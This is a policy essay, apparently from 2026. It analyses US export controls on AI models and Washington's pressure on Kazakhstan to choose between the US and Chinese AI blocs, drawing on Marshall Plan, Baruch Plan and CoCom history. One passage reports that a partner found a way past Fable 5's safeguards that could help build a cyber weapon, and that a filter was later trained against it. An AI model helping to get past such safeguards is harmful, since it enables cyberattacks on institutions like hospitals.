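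On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement, which would be easier to reverse than a full repeal. The middle tier had reason to welcome the end of the caps, but under the rule each country had known roughly how many chips it could count on for three years. Separate deals such as Qatar's give that assurance only to the countries that get them.

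On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the chip for that market to stay within earlier American limits. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. The same officials could refuse or grant the licences without changing any regulation.

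This time the customer was a rival, so the effect on allies was indirect. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted their own sales of chipmaking machines to China after Washington urged them to put security ahead of revenue. By August Washington was taking a share of the revenue from the H20, a chip it had blocked on security grounds in April, which gave both countries reason to wonder how long it would stand by its next such request. China responded much as the game predicts. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 once it was available again. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had reacted to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home.

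### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A directive of 12 June 2026 took a working AI service away from an ally, which neither of those decisions had done. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

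The order was another "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to doubt. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply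 as a release of the model's technology. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, since a reply that helps someone mount a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. Either way, a European ministry that had read the department's opinions would have had little reason to expect the order.

On 14 June the European Commission said that US export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American regulations could arbitrarily cut off their projects. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British users were not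 exempt from the controls.

On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, starting with American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials when it detects malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

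Allied users lost access but were not coerced, because the pressure was on Anthropic and nobody asked the users for anything. In the game, the direct loss was small. Nineteen days at a rate of 2 a year instead of 10 reduces the year's value from 10 to about 9.6, and many users could switch to another model in the meantime. The larger effect was probably on p, since followers now knew that a cut-off could come overnight.

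The episode also shows that the game leaves out security fears. A leader that cuts access because it fears a cyberattack is not weighing a payoff of 9 against 5, so the prospect of losing customers may not stop it.

### The case for an emergency power

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

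Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also expose. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration attack. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

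The case for an emergency power does not depend on who was right in June, because a supplier may discover only after release that a model helps people do serious harm. If it must give customers months of notice, attackers can keep using the model during that time. If it has promised never to interrupt the service, it must break that promise or leave the danger in place. Followers also have an interest in this power, because attackers can use a jailbroken American model against a French hospital as easily as against an American one. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

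Suppliers can avoid some emergencies by releasing models more slowly. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign customers may have resented the wait, but they lost no service because they had not yet built anything on the model.

A follower can accept an emergency power that its supplier uses rarely and briefly. In the example, relying on the supplier would still be worth far more than 6 even with one nineteen-day suspension every year. That average is misleading for a power grid, where a single day without access might be intolerable, but a grid operator should keep a backup anyway.

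It is harder to tell an emergency from a pretext. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An outsider could therefore reasonably suspect that security was not the only motive.

### Promises that are costly to break

Companies can promise continued access, but their governments can overrule them. In April 2025 Microsoft told European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise is useful, but litigation is slow. One of Anthropic's customers, an American firm with employees in Canada, sued over the June directive eleven days after it arrived, and the department lifted the controls a week later for reasons unrelated to the suit.

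A treaty would commit the government itself, but it is hard to conclude because it needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Trade agreements commonly let governments do what they consider necessary for their own security, which is the usual justification for export controls. An act of Congress might constrain the government more, by requiring the Commerce Department to give allies its reasons for restricting them and by ending any restriction after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it. It could also open the restrictions to ordinary judicial review, from which the 2018 act largely exempts them.

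In the game, even a very impatient leader gains nothing by squeezing if it must first give the follower enough notice to switch. It earns 5 during the notice period and 1 afterwards, and never collects the payoff of 9. But the leader can break a promise of notice as it can any other promise. Britain's Marshall agreement provided for up to nine months of consultation and notice, yet the American administrator could stop aid much sooner. Any AI agreement would also need an exception for emergencies, and most disputes would be about when that exception applied.

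Local hosting requires less trust if a company in the follower's own country holds the model's weights and runs them on its own chips. But each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, and a supplier that found a dangerous flaw would have to persuade each host to act. Suppliers could reduce both risks by licensing only models a year or so old, whose abilities rivals have probably matched. A ministry with such a copy could fall back on it during a suspension like June's.

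Chip stockpiles also delay the effects of a cutoff. Suppose a country runs 100,000 chips and 4 per cent fail each year. With 10,000 spares, it could replace every failure for two and a half years. At $40,000 each, the spares would cost $400 million and would become outdated in storage, so the country would do better to use them right away and cut back less important uses in a crisis. It would still need American permission to buy them.

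These reserves help even if they don't match the original service. Suppose local copies and spare chips raise the value to the follower of relying on the leader during a squeeze from 2 to 5, and reduce what the leader can take from 9 to 6. The follower can then rely on the leader as long as the chance of a squeeze is at most four-fifths. Restraint is worthwhile even for a leader with a discount factor of one-fifth, because a squeeze gains it 1 now and still loses it 4 in every later year.

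Shared control of licensing would bind the supplier most tightly, since it could not withdraw access without its partners' agreement. But Congress refused in 1948 to let any international body decide how much Marshall Plan aid a country got, and Belfield expects the United States to reject voting rules that would let other countries outvote it.

A narrower version might have a better chance. The United States could keep the right to suspend access on its own for fourteen days. The suspension would then lapse for members unless a panel of their governments reviewed the evidence and voted to extend it. Under that rule, the June restrictions would have come before the panel on 26 June, the day Washington began to restore Mythos 5 to American organisations. Canadian and European members would probably have asked why their power companies and hospitals had to wait.

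## What happens to states told to choose a side

A government that fears losing American AI overnight can protect itself by keeping a Chinese supplier as well. Kazakhstan has joined both powers' AI organisations, and in August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to its partners ruling out membership in both. Czechoslovakia tried something similar in July 1947, when it accepted an invitation to discuss Marshall aid while remaining a Soviet ally. Stalin made it withdraw within three days.

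### Moscow changes its mind

Marshall's offer was formally open to all of Europe, and Soviet leaders at first took it seriously. In *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, Parrish and Narinsky (1994) trace their thinking through newly opened Soviet archives. The Soviet ambassador in Washington warned on 9 June that a Western bloc was beginning to form. The economist Evgenii Varga was more hopeful, arguing that the United States had to lend abroad to sell its surplus goods and soften a coming slump. This implied that Moscow might get credits without accepting harsh conditions. On 22 June the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had his ambassadors encourage Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part.

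Molotov met Bevin and Bidault in Paris on 27 June. He brought a delegation of more than 100, which suggests he had not come only to refuse. He wanted each country to list its needs and the ministers to forward the lists to Washington. Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint committee to examine the requests and fit them into one plan. Moscow saw this as a way for the West to get inside the economies of Eastern Europe. On 30 June Molotov received an intelligence report that Clayton and British ministers had already agreed in London on joint committees, and would oppose reparations to the Soviet Union from current German production. On 2 July he refused to take part.

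Moscow then sent its allies three different instructions in three days. On 5 July it told them to attend the next conference, object to the plan and walk out with as many other delegations as they could. On the night of 6 July it asked them to delay their answers, and the next night it told them to refuse. Seven governments, including Finland's, refused. Czechoslovakia had already accepted in public, and its Communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, told a Soviet diplomat that his cabinet would not support a reversal.

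### Stalin and the Czechoslovak ministers

Gottwald flew to Moscow on 9 July with two non-Communist ministers, Jan Masaryk and Prokop Drtina. Stalin saw him alone first, and Gottwald agreed to withdraw before his colleagues had met Stalin. *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan* (Kaplan and Mastný) publishes the Czechoslovak minutes of the full meeting that night. Stalin called attendance a "question of friendship" and said the great powers were using credits as a pretext to isolate the Soviet Union.

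Masaryk explained that his country depended on the West for 60 to 80 per cent of its raw materials, and asked whether it could attend for one day and then leave. Stalin refused even that because it would be a success for the Western powers and might sway Sweden and Switzerland. When Masaryk asked for a consolation prize, Stalin offered 200,000 tonnes of wheat, two-thirds of what Gottwald said the country needed, along with barley and oats. He also promised to buy pipes, railway wagons and electric motors, and suggested wording for the refusal. The cabinet in Prague revoked its acceptance on 10 July after a long argument.

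This was coercion by the definition used here. Czechoslovakia relied on its treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union for protection against Germany, and Stalin made that friendship depend on whether it attended the Paris conference. The wheat was an inducement, but he offered it only after Gottwald had given in. Stalin let the ministers explain their difficulties at length but conceded nothing on Paris.

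Bilateral agreements had been turning Eastern Europe's trade towards Moscow since 1945. In the summer of 1947 the Soviet Union signed more, which Western newspapers called the Molotov Plan, and in January 1949 it founded Comecon, an economic organisation for the bloc. Czechoslovakia could obtain grain and sell machinery through these arrangements, but they could not provide the dollars it needed for Western raw materials.

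Parrish argues that Czechoslovak and Polish interest in the American money showed Stalin how incomplete his control was. That September, to tighten his control, he had nine Communist parties set up a joint body, the Cominform. The Czechoslovak delegate complained there that his party was particularly weak in the foreign ministry. Five months later the Communists took full power in Prague. The attempt to deal with both sides had helped persuade Stalin to stop tolerating coalition governments that might try it again.

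### Did Washington want a refusal?

The British scholars Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe have argued that American policy divided Europe at least as much as Soviet actions did, because Washington designed the Plan to keep Moscow out. There is good evidence that Western governments hoped the Soviet Union would refuse to join. Bevin and Bidault separately told Ambassador Caffery that they hoped for this, and that they had invited Molotov mainly to protect themselves from left-wing critics at home. Clayton and Bevin discussed how to keep the Soviet Union out without openly barring it. American officials also decided that Eastern European countries could join only if they stopped orienting their economies almost exclusively towards Moscow.

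Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, thinks the charge goes too far. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, advised Marshall to "play it straight", and when reporters asked, Marshall insisted that the aid was open to every country west of Asia. Some of the department's economists did want a plan for the whole continent. The two sides had already been drifting apart over Germany for more than a year, and Moscow was tightening its hold on Hungary, where it forced out the prime minister in the weeks around Marshall's speech. Whatever Bidault had told Caffery, he worked harder than anyone else in Paris for a compromise.

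The evidence shows that Washington chose terms Moscow was likely to reject and was relieved when Moscow rejected them, but not that the Americans would have turned Molotov away if he had accepted. His acceptance would have put them in an awkward position with Congress, and Narinsky calls the walkout a serious diplomatic blunder for that reason. Bidault said later that Molotov "had chosen the only way to lose for sure". The motives mattered less for the Czechoslovaks, because they wanted to go to Paris and Moscow stopped them.

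### Kazakhstan signs twice

In late June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. On 16 July Kazakhstan and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the other founders. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at Shanghai's World AI Conference and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

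WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China ratified the founding agreement in November. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who described the ratification as taking the lead, so some other signatories may not yet be legally bound.

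Kazakhstan had practical reasons to join both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, says the country wants to depend less on oil and cannot make the technology it needs. China supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack, but the chips, the most important part, come from the United States. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The government also plans a $10 billion group of data centres with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city.

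Kazakhstan's metals give it bargaining power. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also plans to produce gallium, which is used in some chips and whose supply China dominates.

### The letter

Reuters reported on the State Department's draft letter on 14 August, in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the American declaration on AI opportunity in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said. It described signing Pax Silica as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft did not name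 China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that countries that signed up with Beijing would be excluded. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

There appears to be no public report that Washington ever sent the letter. It was still unsent on 19 August, and two days later the State Department had not publicly adopted the letter's position. American pressure continued without the letter. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported signals from Washington that a country might not be able to stay on both sides.

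Kazakhstan stayed on both sides anyway. On 2 October its main telecoms company and two partners, one of them linked to the American developer Firebird, signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Kazakhstan still belonged to both organisations on 22 October, and on 9 November *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still called its partnerships dual. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration that month, but Germany and the Netherlands did not sign either, so its absence is not a clear sign of punishment.

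No second country is known to have joined both groups by late October. The leak may have deterred some governments, although few may have wanted to join both anyway. The published totals also stopped rising, at 25 for Pax Silica in October and 38 for WAICO in November.

### What China offers

China presents its offer as a defence of other countries' freedom to choose. In a paper it submitted to a United Nations meeting in July 2026, it said countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing AI. Since 2023 it has said that states supplying AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty. Xi told the Shanghai conference that no single country should monopolise AI. The Foreign Ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and building skills in poorer countries, and state media report that China has promised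 developing countries 5,000 training places.

The models are the most tangible part of the offer. According to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, and developers have made over 300,000 variants of them. Google's Gemma had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. Automated systems may download the same file many times, so these counts are higher than the number of people who use the models, but Qwen's lead is very large.

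This offer has attractions for the government of Laos. The government gets a model it can adapt to its own language, perhaps with training for the people who will run it, and Beijing has not asked it to stay out of American groups. China admitted Kazakhstan to WAICO three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica.

The offer looks weaker when judged by how much say members get. Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement promises "extensive consultation" but does not mention votes. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and was the first country reported to have ratified the agreement. If it also pays most of the costs, small members may find it hard to change the agenda even with equal votes. Unlike the OEEC, WAICO has no large sum of money for its members to divide.

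How easily a country can leave China's side depends on what it has taken from China. It can leave WAICO and keep a model it has downloaded, but Alibaba's cloud can be cut off as easily as Microsoft's. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some leading Chinese models on security grounds. If it imposes those restrictions, users abroad might get no successors to the models they have. Despite its respect for other countries' choices, Beijing has also exploited their dependence by using its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate in its tariff dispute with Washington.

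### A model three months behind

Chinese open-weight models are a plausible alternative to American ones because they are now only slightly behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026.

A three-month delay hardly matters for routine office work, but it may matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model. The alternative therefore gives a government more bargaining power over routine public services than over cyber defence.

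The earlier game shows how a good alternative limits what a supplier can take. A country whose own AI was worth only 1 would stay with a supplier worth 10 unless the supplier took more than 9. If it can now download a model worth 8, the country does better by leaving once the supplier takes more than 2. But if the supplier's government controls the chips, the country may have to run the downloaded model on inferior hardware, where the model is worth perhaps 3, and the supplier can then take up to 7.

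Kazakhstan's position is close to that last case. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published, and it could switch to Qwen. But its plans for 100,000 more processors depend on Nvidia, and presumably on American licences. Open weights have reduced Washington's control over which models Kazakhstan uses much more than its control over how much computing the country can do.

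The alternative also has to be kept up to date. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models tomorrow, a ministry's copy of the best one would be about fifteen months behind the frontier a year later. The ministry could then switch to open-weight models from American firms or France's Mistral, even if those were somewhat further behind than the Chinese ones had been. As long as such firms keep publishing, Chinese restrictions would leave the ministry somewhat further behind, but not stuck with an ageing model. American open-weight models therefore protect other countries against Beijing as well as Washington. Either government may still limit open weights, because letting anyone download them carries its own dangers.

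### Should Washington insist on a choice?

An American official quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) argued that a country cannot be a credible partner in one camp while taking part in a rival camp led by China. One reason is that a Pax Silica member that also works closely with Beijing might pass on any discussions about which factory or mineral the members' supply chains depend on most. That member's companies might also resell restricted chips.

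A country with ties to both sides might not be loyal in a crisis. If China stopped exporting gallium and Washington asked Kazakhstan to send its whole gallium output to Pax Silica members, Kazakhstan would have good reason to hesitate because it has a long border with China. Fairness is also a concern. Japan and the Netherlands have given up sales of chipmaking machines to China at Washington's request. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, notes that Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities. If a country can have those and keep all its Chinese business, governments that made sacrifices may ask why they had to.

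These are good reasons to restrict particular dealings with China, but not to ban membership of WAICO. A country could leave WAICO and still fill its data centres with Huawei equipment, or stay in and keep such equipment out of the building that holds its American chips. Washington can control the chips directly through export licences, as it has in Qatar. The Marshall Plan took a similar approach. Congress told the ECA to withhold supplies that recipients would use to make restricted goods for the Soviet bloc, but Britain and France remained in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe with the Soviet Union.

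Kazakhstan also signed a non-binding declaration in June that Washington now wants to treat as a commitment. If the United States had said at the start that members must stay out of rival groups, that would have been a condition on a new offer, which Kazakhstan could have declined without losing much. Adding the condition after Kazakhstan joined, with exclusion as the penalty, is closer to a threat. Other governments would have reason to wonder what else Washington might add to a text they had signed.

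An ultimatum also works only if the American offer is worth more to a country than what it must give up. Japan would readily choose Pax Silica. A poor country offered a place in a forum and a share of an uncertain $250 million fund might prefer free models and Chinese training. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) expects states to manage their dependence separately at each level, from minerals to legal rules, instead of picking a side. If she is right, Washington would do better to ask many countries for a few specific promises than to ask a few for complete loyalty.

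### Why 1947 is an imperfect guide

The superpowers' roles have partly reversed. In 1947 the United States made an open offer, whatever it privately hoped, and the Soviet Union forced its neighbours to refuse. In 2026 China's organisation has no stated bar on joint membership, while the United States has drafted an ultimatum. China is behind in chips and leading models, so it gains more than the United States does when countries mix suppliers, and its openness does not make it the more generous partner.

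Washington also has much less power over Kazakhstan than Stalin had over Czechoslovakia. Gottwald led both the government and a party that took instructions from Moscow, so Stalin could settle the matter with him before the other ministers came in. No Kazakh party takes orders from Washington. Kazakhstan's two largest neighbours, Russia and China, belong to WAICO, so leaving WAICO might be more dangerous than losing a place in Pax Silica. Stalin got his answer within a day, whereas Kazakhstan was still in both groups almost three months after the letter leaked.

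The Soviet Union could not replace the Marshall aid that Czechoslovakia gave up, because it had wheat to offer but no dollars. China can replace much of what an American AI company sells, though not yet the best chips. A country can also run a Chinese model on American chips. Marshall aid was harder to combine with Soviet planning, because recipients had to open their accounts to one another and coordinate their plans.

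The biggest difference is in the consequences of a wrong choice. Czechoslovakia lost its chance of American aid and, within eight months, its democracy. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica and did nothing else, Kazakhstan would miss some meetings and perhaps lose some investment. Refusing to license the chips for Ekibastuz would hurt Kazakhstan far more, and Washington could do that without sending a letter.

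## Whether agreed rules can contain dangerous AI capabilities

Kazakhstan will suffer most of the harm if it chooses its AI suppliers badly, just as Switzerland would have if it had been wrong to refuse an aid agreement in 1948. Safety rules are different, because a government that refuses them can endanger people elsewhere. If one country lets a company release a model that helps amateurs break into hospital computers, the hospitals they attack may be on another continent. A model that gives real help with biological weapons, or one that its developer can no longer control, could also harm people in other countries.

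Giving countries a tolerable alternative to joining therefore looks less attractive for AI safety rules than it did for the Marshall Plan, where a country's ability to refuse made its agreement worth more. If refusing safety rules is easy and profitable, some government will probably refuse them, and the others will share the danger.

### Twenty states, each 95 per cent reliable

Suppose 20 states could each host the training of a dangerous model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying an agreed rule for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, about 36 per cent. On average, one state a year breaks the rule. For a 95 per cent chance that all 20 obey, each state would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of obeying. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's protection depends on the least reliable member.

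Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and the chance that every state complies depends heavily on how those decisions are linked. Suppose each of 20 states complies in 95 per cent of years. If they all comply or cheat together, full compliance also occurs in 95 per cent of years. But if exactly one state cheats each year, and each is equally likely to be the one, full compliance never occurs. Shared inspections and a common fear of the technology make the first pattern more likely. The second becomes more likely if compliance elsewhere makes cheating more profitable, for instance because developers move to the one country that lets them train what they like. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

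Twenty states may also be too many, because few countries have enough advanced chips to train a leading model. With five states, the same calculation gives 77 per cent. Not every breach leads to a disaster, either. Still, the example shows that an agreement can fail even if most governments keep it, which was not true of the Marshall Plan.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and expected others to build them. That March, a group led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. They reasoned that inspectors might struggle to tell whether a national plant was making fuel or explosives. If nations were not allowed to run such plants,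 finding a national plant would prove a violation.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch did so at the United Nations on 14 June. He kept the international authority and added punishments. Under his version, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of its stock, but only once the control system was working. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment, saying there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

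The Soviet Union could usually expect to be outvoted in the UN, so the veto was its main protection there. Acheson thought Baruch's clause did more harm than good. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, whatever the voting rule.

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that all states sign a convention banning the production, storage and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

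On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb, did not support it. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of the plants that governments declared, but still rejected international ownership. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

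A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners manage Soviet mines. The order of the steps was a more basic obstacle, and would be for AI too. A leader will want inspections before giving up its advantage, while a follower will want the leader to give something up before accepting inspections.

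### CoCom and the Battle Act

The United States and its allies did better with the narrower aim of keeping strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 without a treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus, and each enforced the lists through its own export licences. Any member could therefore veto a change, which let allies block additions they disliked and let the United States block removals.

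Congress added a threat with the Battle Act of October 1951, which required the president to end American aid to any country that knowingly allowed shipments of arms or atomic materials to the Soviet bloc. For other strategic goods, such as oil and certain machinery, the president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

Washington never carried out this threat to cut off aid against a member of CoCom. In 1952 Denmark delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union under an earlier trade agreement, and Truman decided to continue Danish aid. He later made similar exceptions for Britain, France and Italy. But Washington treated Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), a poor country outside the committee, as ineligible for aid until the mid-1950s because it was selling rubber to China.

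The allies traded a good deal with the bloc anyway. Under British pressure, CoCom cut its main embargo list in 1954 from about 260 items to 170. During the Korean War the members had adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits on its own in 1957, and most of the others soon followed.

The threat may still have had some effect, since a government might quietly turn down a sale to avoid a quarrel with Congress. But carrying it out against Denmark would have weakened an ally that Washington was paying to rearm. Threatening the Netherlands over AI rules would be similarly awkward, because American chip companies need Dutch machines.

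CoCom lasted until 1994, largely because its members agreed on its core purpose of denying the Soviet Union weapons technology. But a government's consent did not guarantee that its companies would obey. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with Norwegian control systems. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. The Japanese and Norwegian governments had agreed to ban such sales, but the machines were in a Soviet shipyard for years before the sale became public.

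### From promises to fines

Most AI rules that governments and companies have announced since September 2026 rely on promises. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024. The table lists four arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN framework, November 2026 | Nobody until governments negotiate it | An independent body that nobody has yet designed | None proposed so far |
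| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies that sign, by promise | National authorities and outside evaluators | None of its own |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, by promise | The companies' own staff, outside auditors and boards | None in law |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Companies that offer such models in the EU | The European Commission | Fines and loss of market access |

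António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made his proposal on 23 November at a summit in Barbados. He wanted governments to develop a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) adds that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to the timetable.

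His plan would give many more countries a voice. He said 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something more concrete. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said of the power to cut off a model. That power would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from one that attackers were running abroad.

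Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such efforts usually begin with promises because governments can agree on principles quickly and write them into the work of existing institutions later, whereas treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. Klein and Patrick expect many overlapping bodies instead of a single AI agency. This lets a small group move ahead when the whole UN cannot, but it also lets a government that dislikes one body's rules join or create another. China and the United States already have rival AI organisations, and a developer that wanted lenient rules could look for a country that belonged to the organisation with looser rules.

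The Paris Call is an example of a small group moving ahead. Six governments and ten companies had signed when President Emmanuel Macron of France announced it on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The next day's list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Macron later put the number of national leaders at 18. The Call lacked the two governments with the most power over AI, the United States and China, and two of the largest AI developers, Google and Meta. None of the four had signed by 10 November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

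The text commits developers to being able to shut down models, even during training, but only "within their control". Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they promise to obey national authorities' safety standards, which may be strict in one country and barely exist in another. Governments agreed to publish test results in a common format, but they agreed mainly to explore whether a new mechanism would help with reporting dangerous incidents. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the urgent priorities, the Canadian copy leaves it out, and none creates an inspectorate.

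Britain's signature is a small sign of progress, because in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier summit in Paris. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government thought the declaration lacked practical clarity and neglected national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could hold the AI industry back.

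Washington has preferred arrangements with its own companies. On 29 September President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as providing four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law.

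The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may well find problems that a company's own staff have missed, but the Accord gives the government no legal power to stop a company that ignores their findings, and it gives foreign governments no role.

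### Europe's rules and America's companies

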